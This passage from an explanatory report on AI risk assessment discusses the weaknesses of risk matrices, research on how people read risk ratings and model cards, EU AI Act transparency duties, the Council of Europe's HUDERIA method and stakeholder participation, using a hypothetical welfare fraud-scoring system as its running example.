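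Many published matrices don't meet Cox's conditions. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of papers, most of which contained inconsistently coloured matrices. In some cases, red cells contained smaller risks than yellow ones.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices value them mainly as a way to direct attention. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, they quickly show senior managers the most significant issues without too much detail about minor ones. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but argues that matrices prompt useful discussion. Talbot also objects that Cox's critique tests matrices in isolation from their real use.

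A team that discusses why B outranks A may well notice the mistake, but an executive or regulator who receives only the finished scores can't benefit from that discussion.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data. They used a risk matrix, with criteria adapted from the UK's National Health Service, to rate 12 infections that a blood transfusion can pass on, including HIV, hepatitis B and syphilis. The frequencies came mostly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. More severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but every risk rated medium was still larger than every risk rated low. The matrix did hide large differences within a rating, as the largest risk rated low was about 1,000 times the smallest with that rating.

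The researchers found a reversal only after generating four extra data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but gave a low rating to TT virus, a real infection with an estimated risk of 10. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The test covered only twelve infections, and none rated high, so the data couldn't show whether the matrix would identify the most serious risks. Cox also recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, instead of calling for a ban.

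A usable matrix should also lead different people to the same rating. Under NHS guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, results should be consistent when staff in different roles and professions use the matrix. However, according to an ISO standard on risk assessment techniques, using a matrix is very subjective, and ratings tend to vary significantly between raters. Under the same standard, users can't add ratings up, for example by treating several low risks as one medium risk.

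Clearer categories can remove some of this variation. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, redesigned the matrix for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. In their example, a warning requires at least a 10% chance of rain in one category. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain therefore triggers no warning, while a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse triggers a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including a 9% chance of extreme rain.

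Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories. Forecasters rate the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", then "extreme", and issue the highest warning that any of these ratings triggers. The 27% would then trigger at least a yellow warning. They also define every category numerically, so two forecasters with the same probabilities have to issue the same warning, and the agency can later score the forecasts against what happened.

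The welfare agency could use nested categories too. A household whose payments stop might miss one rent payment, fall months behind or lose its home, and a team that must choose one severity band will ignore some of these outcomes. But nesting wouldn't correct the order of A and B, because the chance of harming at least 100 people is still 9% for A and 11% for B. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, such as the tenfold bands above, because they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes. The example shows that errors remain even with those scales.

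### What people understand from a matrix

Even a well-designed matrix only helps if its readers know what the bands mean. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this understanding in 2,699 people, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. Participants read about hypothetical flood risks on a scale with five likelihood bands and five impact bands. Each likelihood band was five times as high as the one below, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

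In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw risks presented in one of four ways: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph. Eight questions were basic, such as how likely a risk was or which of two risks had the greater impact. Eighteen harder questions required comparing risks, such as working out which of two had fallen more after a flood defence project.

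Most people could find a risk on the grid, and every group did well on the basic questions, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. On the questions about comparing risks, the averages out of 18 were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored significantly higher than the text group, and the difference was small.

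The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels and the position of the key. Half the participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and the rest saw geometric labels (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625) that show the fivefold steps. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before.

| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
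| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, key built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, key built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

On the comparison questions, people given geometric labels scored an average of 10.39 out of 18, compared with 7.61 for people given ordinary labels. Part of the gain could have come from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, since the answers can nearly be read off the geometric labels. But a clear advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

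The labels affected scores much more than whether people saw a matrix or text. People who read text with geometric labels and a separate key scored higher than people who saw an ordinary matrix with ordinary labels. When the researchers combined the basic and comparison questions, both kinds of matrix beat text, with averages of 13.99 and 14.26 out of 24 against 12.90, but this difference was smaller than the one the labels made.

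Geometric labels have some drawbacks. People who saw them did very slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that a label such as 625 can make a rough estimate look precise. For severity, the researchers could simply tell participants that each level of flood damage was five times as bad as the last, but an AI provider would have to justify saying this about "moderate" and "significant" harm to someone's rights.

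Among participants, 42% preferred the ordinary labels and 35% preferred the geometric ones. Sutherland and colleagues note that people's preferences for risk graphics generally have little to do with how well they understand them. This is another reason to be careful with the high clarity ratings that testers gave the Nokia team's report template.

Specialists can also find logarithmic scales difficult. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in the United States, of whom 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes. In their own experiments, people who already used risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so an organisation that changes its matrix should expect to retrain existing users. The UK government adopted the logarithmic shape for its 2020 National Risk Register.

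### Colours and the highly numerate

The experiments above left out colour, which most organisations add to their matrices. Suppose the provider colours every score of 10 or more red and can afford only one of two measures. The first reduces the chance of risk B from 11% to 9%, which turns B from red to yellow and lowers the expected harm by about two people. The second reduces the chance of a different risk, which would also harm 110 people, from 90% to 20%. That risk stays red, even though the expected harm falls by 77 people.

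Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, report preliminary evidence that people's decisions are biased towards measures that move a risk into a cell of another colour in a risk matrix. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. They also tested cells split between two colours, and they advise against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The size of the bias is unclear, because their short summary gives no sample or effect sizes and the full paper was still under review when they wrote it.

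The result is plausible, because people who are good with numbers are still influenced by other aspects of how information is presented. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, respondents chose between a deal with a certain result and a risky one. When the results were described as jobs gained, 67% chose the certain deal, but when they were described as jobs lost, 59% chose the risky one. This pattern was stronger among more numerate respondents.

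If the people who allocate an organisation's safety budget share the colour bias, they might keep paying for small changes near a boundary while large risks remain well inside the red. Any score that determines a category could create the same temptation, including the score that sets the impact level in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

### Words, percentages and frequencies

Many matrices label their likelihood bands "unlikely", "possible" or "likely". Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) recounts a finding by Budescu and colleagues that people can interpret such terms very differently even with specific guidelines on what they mean. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the matrix above, an 80% chance would imply four times as much expected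 harm as a 20% chance.

Institutions also draw the bands in different places, so someone who moves from one matrix to another can't assume that the lowest band means the same thing. In the UK's National Risk Register, the lowest likelihood band covered chances below 0.2%. Taggart and Wilke report that the lowest band for the UK weather service's warnings went up to 20%, a hundred times as high.

Numbers remove that ambiguity, but their format also matters. A frequency such as "3 out of 10 applicants with several jobs" shows which group the number describes, unlike a bare 30%. Frequencies are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. More people misjudge which risk is higher when they see "1 in 500" beside "1 in 100" than "1 in 500" beside "5 in 500". For this reason, Sutherland and colleagues switched to a common denominator for their second experiment.

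People can even make different choices when the same frequency is written differently. Pighin (2023) offered people a sure loss or a lottery in which they might lose their money. Fewer people preferred the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 10, than when it was written with larger but equivalent numbers, such as 10 in 100. The effect persisted when the lottery was the better choice on average, but disappeared when its advantage was larger.

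Pictures of frequencies don't necessarily improve decisions either. In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022) had 88 students play a game in which they could try to defuse a bomb or pass. Success earned them 10 points, and an explosion lost them between 10 and 290. Some students saw the chance of an explosion as a percentage, while others saw it as an icon array, a grid of 100 squares with, for example, 15 scattered red ones for a 15% chance. Over 75 rounds, the two groups had similar scores and were equally poor at telling good bets from bad ones.

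A second experiment with 113 students added arrays with the red icons grouped together. Neither kind of array significantly improved performance, but students who saw scattered icons took fewer risks, especially when the chance of an explosion was higher. A third experiment suggested that scattered icons make a probability look larger than it is. The scores varied so widely that these experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Still, they show that a graphic can make people more cautious without helping them choose better.

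None of these experiments asked people to read a risk rating for an AI system. Such ratings may be harder to read because the likelihood is often uncertain. One of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed was troubled by risks that could be 10% or 90% likely. The matrix above puts such a risk in band 4 at either likelihood, so the rating would look settled even though the expected harm is nine times as high at 90% as at 10%.

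## Writing one assessment for specialists and the public

A risk rating usually appears in a longer document whose readers want different things from it. An organisation could write a separate document for each group of readers, but it would then have to keep them consistent. It could instead write one document for everybody, and model cards are the best-known attempt at this.

### Model cards and their readers

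A model card is a short document that describes what an AI model is for, how well it performs, and its known biases and limitations. Google markets its model cards to both "experts and non-experts" (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, 2024). But one person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" and didn't know whether it met the needs of the engineer's client. Another thought model cards looked more like the summary of an academic paper than a general introduction to a model.

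Writing for non-specialists can also make an assessment less useful to specialists. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, give an example of a plain-language description that policymakers can follow. They say it would be insufficient for AI researchers but would give policymakers enough of a basis to ask follow-up questions.

In 2023, Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues tested shorter and longer model cards on non-experts. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), participants considered the short version easier to understand than the longer ones, but it made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These results reflect participants' impressions, and a short card can seem clear because it leaves out the difficult part. The lower trust isn't necessarily a problem, because the right amount of trust depends on how good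 the system is.

Shortening a document also doesn't add information that was missing from it. Kawakami and colleagues asked 19 people who work on AI policy, 13 from civil society organisations and six from law or regulation, to think aloud while reading a completed model card or similar document. An attorney said that the card for a face recognition model "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". A civil society researcher objected to treating accuracy as the main concern: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another, reading Meta's explanation of how Instagram chooses posts, found that it listed only some of the rules and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones.

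Participants also suspected companies of publishing these documents mainly for models that make the companies look good. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on a sentiment analysis product thought its limitations were so serious that listing them wasn't enough while the product was still on sale. Several participants wanted information that the documents rarely cover, such as who decided what problem the model should solve.

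Plainer language would not have fixed most of these complaints. The complaints may understate the discontent, because the researchers did the study at Microsoft and some people they approached refused on moral grounds to take part in research the company funded. But the participants speak for affected people professionally, so their needs may differ from those of an applicant asking about her own case.

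### From sketches to a card

Bogucka and colleagues, the Nokia Bell Labs team that designed the 2024 report template, next tried to make a much shorter document for both specialists and the public. They began with three one-hour focus groups of four people each. The 12 participants were five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public. The team found the first five through an internal company mailing list and asked them to suggest others. All 12 worked in academia or industry and their median age was 27.5, so the four members of the public were probably not very typical.

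Each group looked at two existing labels for AI services, modelled on food and energy labels. Participants listed what they would want from a card and sorted their ideas into things it must, should, could and won't have. They then read a report on an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots in CCTV footage. After looking through 14 design patterns, such as icons, charts and traffic lights, they sketched their own cards on paper.

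The researchers grouped the participants' ideas into eight requirements. Five concern what the card should contain:

- the data the system uses
- its models and how well they perform
- its benefits
- its risks and the measures against them
- how to report a problem and who is responsible for the system

The other three concern design. The card should use simple language and visuals, work on paper and on screen, including for people with impaired vision, and avoid colours or symbols whose meanings vary between cultures.

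The team combined ideas from the sketches into a card for an imaginary supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces, then revised it in five internal sessions. The top of the card explains what the system does, who uses it and whom it affects. A coloured bar beside this shows the system's risk class under the AI Act. The middle lists the benefits, then puts each risk next to the measures meant to reduce it, and a grid marks which groups each risk affects. The next part lists the data collected and the accuracy of the models. The bottom has contact details for complaints, the registered address of the organisation responsible and any certificates. A QR code leads to the full impact assessment report.

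Most phrases in the first version had no more than 11 words. A standard readability formula put the text at a level suitable for 16- to 17-year-olds, which is still fairly demanding for a document meant for everyone.

Readers could also misunderstand the coloured bar. One focus group participant asked for stars showing how safe a system is, but the AI Act's classes depend mainly on what a system is for. A carefully tested welfare system and a carelessly tested one would both get the dark orange of "high risk". The team chose yellow for the class below, although research they cite found that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow signals greater danger. The written labels should help with this.

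### The test with 235 people

Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public through an online platform. All lived in the United States, and the public group roughly matched the country's population by age, sex and race. Each participant did the task twice, once with a card and once with a full report. For each participant, one document described the face recognition checkout and the other described a camera that reads licence plates in a supermarket car park.

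After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed the system, to thank it or ask it to remove the system. Two of the paper's authors rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

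| Measure | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality out of 5, report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality out of 5, card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email, report | 2.61 | 2.95 | 1.57 |
| Arguments per email, card | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.34 |
| Time to read and write, report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time to read and write, card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
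| Usability out of 100, report | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability out of 100, card | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

People in all three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. The average improvement was just over one point for the public and about 1.3 points for the specialists. The report contained much the same information in more detail, so the difference probably comes from the presentation. Because every participant used both kinds of document, differences between people can't easily explain the result.

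Developers' emails outscored the public's by more when both groups used the card (0.61 points) than when both used the report (0.26 points). The public's average with the card, 2.92, was still slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Part of the gap between the groups may come from the task, because the raters expected good emails to mention safeguards, and a customer writing a thank-you note has less reason to discuss them than a compliance expert does. The raters also knew which group each writer belonged to, which may have affected their scores.

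Usability followed a similar pattern. The public gained most from the card but still gave it the lowest usability score of the three groups. People usually treat about 68 as average on this scale, so the public's score of 63 suggests that the card improved on a poor document but was still not especially easy to use.

### Whether better emails mean better understanding

The raters scored emails partly by how many risks and safeguards they included. Under the scoring guide, a 3 required at least two risks and two measures against them, and a 4 required more than two of each. The card lists these items side by side in a table, so a participant could raise the score by copying a few rows. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because compliance experts made only slightly more arguments with the card, but their emails scored 1.28 points higher.

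Participants in the study never had to answer a question that had a right or wrong answer. In the flood risk experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, participants lost a mark if they said the wrong risk was greater. In this study, someone could misread the checkout's accuracy figures and still write a clear, well-organised email in its favour. A direct test of understanding would include questions such as how often the system fails, whom it fails most often and what a person can do about it.

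The comparison also depends on the quality of the report. The card's designers wrote it themselves, drawing on published examples, and participants complained that it was wordy, cluttered and full of jargon. A well-edited report with a good summary might have performed much better.

Both systems were imaginary, and no participant stood to lose anything. The paper also includes a card for an assistant that allocates housing benefits, which is much closer to the welfare example, but the researchers did not test it. After the test, they added severity ratings to the cards because a participant had said a filled-in box without an explanation wasn't useful, so readers have not tested the final design either.

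Some specialists thought the card had too little detail. One developer called it "a little simple" and suspected something was missing from the big picture. A compliance expert preferred the report because its detail allowed a thorough analysis. People who argued against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who argued for it, perhaps because an objection needs more evidence. Bogucka and colleagues conclude that cards can't replace detailed reports, particularly where an organisation has to prove it complies with the law.

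### A short summary resting on a full record

The QR code on the card is a simple form of layered documentation, in which a short summary links to a full record and readers read as much as they need. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues recommend the same approach for health AI, arguing that model cards and "nutrition labels" will be useful and safe only if they link to more detailed, open information, fit in with regulation and are tested with users.

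When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed people an interactive model card, most found it overwhelming, but several thought it could be added to a basic card for advanced readers. Another user complained that cards hold information for so many audiences that they are hard to explore with a particular use in mind. Hugging Face noted that letting readers switch between views might solve this.

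In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a website they built to show the results of AI model tests, which can serve as evidence in a risk assessment. The site keeps one record for each result and lets readers switch between views of it. A research view lists the settings the tester did not report, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The summary view, which readers see first, replaces this list with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains in plain language who reported the result, what the test measures and its main caveat.

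Because both views draw on the same record, nobody has to update two documents. All the policy staff the team interviewed said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. Some interviewees praised the tool, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether policymakers understand the summaries.

The project also found that there is often little information to summarise. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a test, only one party had reported a result. The records for the typical test filled only 10.7% of the fields the team wanted, partly because the team itself had collected matching background descriptions for only 211 of the 635 tests. A policymaker reading the plain-language view will often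 learn mainly what is missing. That can prevent overconfidence, but an agency can't use it to determine whether a model is safe to use.

A summary can also omit a risk that matters greatly to its readers. The untested card for the housing benefit assistant lists "faster fraud detection" among the benefits. It lists four risks, which are outdated approval patterns, bias from past approvals, applicants who misunderstand a decision, and greater monitoring of applicants' private lives. It omits false fraud alerts, the main danger to applicants in the welfare example. An applicant who reads only the card would have no reason to look for this risk in the full report.

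Simplification can also introduce errors. The researchers class the licence plate camera as "limited risk" under the AI Act because it processes personal data. That label normally refers to the Act's transparency rules for things like chatbots and AI-generated images, and processing personal data does not in itself trigger those rules. A compliance expert might notice the mistake, but most shoppers would have to trust the coloured bar.

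Layers that people write separately can also become inconsistent. If monitoring turns up a new problem, somebody has to change the card as well as the risk register. The Nokia card shows the date of its last edit, but a reader can't tell from this date whether anything has changed since. The link to the full record is also little use if the provider keeps that record confidential.

### What EU law entitles each reader to know

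The AI Act requires different information about high-risk systems for different readers, but it does not require anything quite like the Nokia card. The table lists the three main duties as the EU adopted them in 2024.

| Reader | Article | Who provides the information | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 13 | Provider | Instructions for use, including the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures |
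| Authority that supervises the market | 27 | Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services | The results of a fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Affected person | 86 | Deployer, on request | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. It is difficult to make a single text both concise and complete, which is a good reason to use layers. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. The welfare software's provider would probably have to tell the agency what its trials found about people with several jobs, but it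 would not have to tell the applicants.

Article 27 requires the agency to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The assessment must describe:

- how the agency will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

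The agency then submits the results to the authority on a template that the Act requires the EU's AI Office to develop. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance have the same duty, but most other private deployers do not. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. For the welfare system, this summary would be the closest thing in the Act to a public card, although an applicant would have to know that the database exists.

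Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system, because people need to know this before they can ask for an explanation.

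The right may not help everyone the welfare software affects. An applicant whose payments stop because of her score would have a strong case for an explanation. But if the agency keeps paying during investigations, it could argue that moving her file up the list isn't a significant enough decision. Article 86 also covers only her own case, so it doesn't entitle her to see the risk register or to learn that people with several jobs face more fruitless investigations.

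These duties depend on one another. The agency must consider the provider's instructions when it assesses the risks, and it can hardly explain the software's role in a decision if the provider never explained the software. A fact the provider leaves out can therefore be missing from all three documents.

The EU has postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 27 until December 2027 for systems like this one. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then either.

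### What practitioners say about meeting the duties

Most of the evidence from practitioners concerns Article 13. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in Europe about explaining AI systems under the Act. The experts included a legal researcher, consultants, a data engineer and two research scientists. The team had approached 50 people, so the eight who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

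The experts agreed that an explanation has to suit its audience and the system's use, and they thought current techniques often fail to do this. One said that SHAP, a common tool that calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output, was too technical for most end users. In the welfare case, SHAP might show an investigator that having four employers in one year added 0.12 to an applicant's score. The investigator would still have to work out whether that is a good reason to open the file, and the applicant would need a different explanation.

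Three experts also said that many organisations lacked staff with the skills to use explanation tools properly. Two said that, in their experience, making a model easier to interpret often makes it less accurate, though the study did not measure this.

Their main complaint was that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several feared that companies would give superficial explanations that meet the wording of the law but help nobody. They asked for explicit standards, rules for particular sectors, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test ways of complying under a regulator's supervision. The team finished the interviews in March 2025, but most of the standards for the Act have yet to take effect.

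The word "user" may cause some confusion. Dhaini and colleagues describe Article 13 as a duty to help users interpret a system's output, which was the wording of the 2021 draft. The final Act uses "deployers" instead. An explanation might therefore satisfy Article 13 if the agency's staff understood it, even if no applicant could.

The people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed also said that companies have little incentive to write down how their products could cause harm, because their lawyers worry that a documented risk will count against the company in court. Article 13 will require providers to disclose known and foreseeable risks to deployers, but providers will still choose the wording. A lawyer may prefer a sentence general enough to describe any system, such as "results may vary between groups", but the agency needs the actual figures for people with several jobs.

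## Who takes part in assessing the risks

A provider's documents, however clear, can only warn about harms that somebody thought of, and developers often know little about where people will use their system. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites a study of machine learning in clinics, where most problems arose because the systems did not fit clinicians' needs and routines. In the welfare example, the developers can work out that an investigation stops payments for five weeks, but a tenants' adviser may also know which landlords start eviction proceedings after one missed payment.

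Outsiders can also change how a team rates severity, which depends on values as well as facts. When a fraud investigation finds nothing, one applicant may think the worst harm was being unable to pay rent, while another may think it was the shame of explaining the investigation to an employer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society group, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) that measurement choices affect what counts as a risk and how severe it seems. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded researchers that a system's acceptability depends partly on the ethical values of the groups where it operates, as well as on people's rights.

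Legitimacy is a separate reason to involve the people affected. Applicants bear the residual risk that an executive accepts for the welfare software, so they can reasonably ask for a say even if the team has already listed every harm correctly.

### Informing, consulting and sharing the decision

An organisation can involve people without giving them any influence. For example, the welfare agency might write to applicants to say that it will use the software and explain how to complain. This informs applicants, which is useful, but the decision to use the software is already final.

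When an organisation consults people, it asks for their views and keeps the decision for itself. For example, the European Commission is accepting comments from anyone until 15 January 2027 on its draft template for Article 27 assessments, and it will decide what to change (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, notice of 16 November 2026). Deployers could also volunteer to test the template on one of their own systems, which probably gives them a more practical way to influence it than an applicant has through the comment form.

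Sharing the decision means the organisation can't go ahead alone. For example, the agency could agree to keep the software off until a tenants' council approves the limit on fruitless investigations. This goes further than in Amsterdam, where the city consulted welfare recipients but kept the final say.

Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", published in 1969, has eight rungs. Arnstein classed informing and consulting people as tokenism because the organisers can ignore what they hear. Real power begins with partnership, two rungs above consultation. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about building software with outside stakeholders. In most of them, the stakeholders had no influence over the core objectives.

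Arnstein's label of "tokenism" is a little harsh on consultation, which can reveal a harm nobody had noticed. Sharing a decision is also difficult, because a council of ten tenants may not represent 40,000 applicants and someone has to choose its members.

### How HUDERIA involves affected people

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law is called HUDERIA. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into a context-based risk analysis, a stakeholder engagement process, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan, with regular reviews afterwards.

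The assessment team normally begins with desk research. It describes the system and its setting, lists who might be affected and makes a first estimate of the risks. It then decides whether the system needs further assessment and whether anyone should build or use it at all. If the possible harms look serious, the team can run the stakeholder process before the detailed assessment. This process is optional and has five steps:

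- **Stakeholder analysis:** the team identifies groups that the system may affect or that may affect it. It considers including people who face disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable or have little influence over the system.
- **Positionality reflection:** team members ask how their own background, training and employer influence which harms they notice, and whose views are missing.
- **Objectives:** the team decides what it wants from the engagement.
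- **Method:** the team chooses a format that suits the participants, allowing for problems such as poor internet access or social isolation, as well as for its own time and budget.
- **Implementation:** the team carries out the engagement and documents it.

The participants' answers inform four variables that HUDERIA uses to rate a harm. The last column of this table shows what applicants might tell the welfare agency.

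| Variable | What it covers | What applicants might add |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | A household without savings can lose its home after five weeks without support |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | One suspended payment affects everyone in the household |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation | Back payments don't restore a tenancy that has ended |
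| Probability | How likely the harm is | Employers of casual staff often issue late or inconsistent payslips |

Any of these answers could justify a higher rating. Under HUDERIA, the team also considers exposure when assessing scope, meaning the proportion of a group that a harm reaches. The welfare team would therefore have to look at the rate of fruitless investigations among people with several jobs as well as among all applicants.

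However, HUDERIA does not specify how to combine the four variables. A team can use a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules, and it can hear everything in the table without changing its rating. The order of the steps is also a weakness, because a team that misses the irregular-income problem during its desk research may rate the software as low risk and never meet the people who would have pointed it out.

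HUDERIA is not legally binding. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, its Committee of Ministers approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the supporting material for the context-based risk analysis on 25 February 2026. The combined document that the Council of Europe published in April 2026 still lacked the detailed material for the stakeholder process, including questions for choosing participants and examples of engagement methods.

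That month, a committee of member states examined a draft of this material. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that members wanted more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and wanted stakeholders' feedback to inform every stage. The committee asked for a revised version, which it planned to examine in writing. The committee's terms of reference set a deadline of 31 December 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page lists a further meeting for 21 to 23 October but no outcome.

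### What guidance recommends and what companies do

Kallina and colleagues asked whether companies already involve people in the ways that guidance on responsible AI recommends. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups, but no companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions, and 26 to understand the setting in which people will use a system. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks better, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to let the public scrutinise systems.

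The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Respondents involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons. They most often wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or concerns (52%), or to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affects.

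Fifty-eight percent of the respondents involved typical users. They involved other people much less often, even when they knew the system affected those people.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects this group | Respondents who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

In statistical tests, respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The tests could easily have missed a difference, since 4% of 130 is only about five people. But the gaps in the table are large regardless of the test results.

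Companies also tend to consult outsiders late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen after a company has decided what the product is for. Eight of the ten interviewees said most contact with outsiders came at this stage. None described setting a system's objectives with its users or the people it would affect, although three had used outside views to check whether management's objective was worth pursuing.

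The interviewees explained this partly by money and partly by office politics. Eight saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and the company's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about bad publicity. The same person felt pressure to "get the answers that we want". In an earlier study by Groves and colleagues, practitioners who favoured public participation also noted that it takes time and resources.

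Legal duties may be a stronger incentive. Only 28% of respondents involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this reason second. Kallina and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of development, in which a company would report how affected communities helped set the system's objective. The AI Act does not require this. One of its recitals mentions that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not oblige them to.

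The respondents were mostly men in the UK, and the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through a paid survey platform. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about the subject, and ordinary practice may be worse than they reported. The comparison is also slightly unfair to companies, because few of them set out to rebalance power. But companies do have reasons to anticipate risks, and Kallina and colleagues judged that current practice helps them do this only for the people who matter commercially.

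### Taking part without changing anything

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies consult people to look responsible and then carry on as before. Kallina and colleagues think vague language makes this easier, because "stakeholder involvement" can mean either a usability test or a shared decision. They would reserve "participatory development" for projects that involve at-risk communities and affected people who don't use the system, and call advice from specialists "expert involvement".

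At the National Academies workshop in June 2024, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that even projects that involve frontline workers and community members rarely let them help design how AI is measured. Specialists choose the measures, and the resulting evaluations can be misleading.

The welfare agency, for example, might define success as the money it recovers per investigation. If the provider retrains the model to spare people with several jobs and the agency recovers slightly less, the change will look like a failure. Tenants' groups might instead count the weeks of support that the agency wrongly withholds, by which the same change would look like a success. If the agency consults these groups only about the results, its choice of measure may already have determined whether the change is judged a success.

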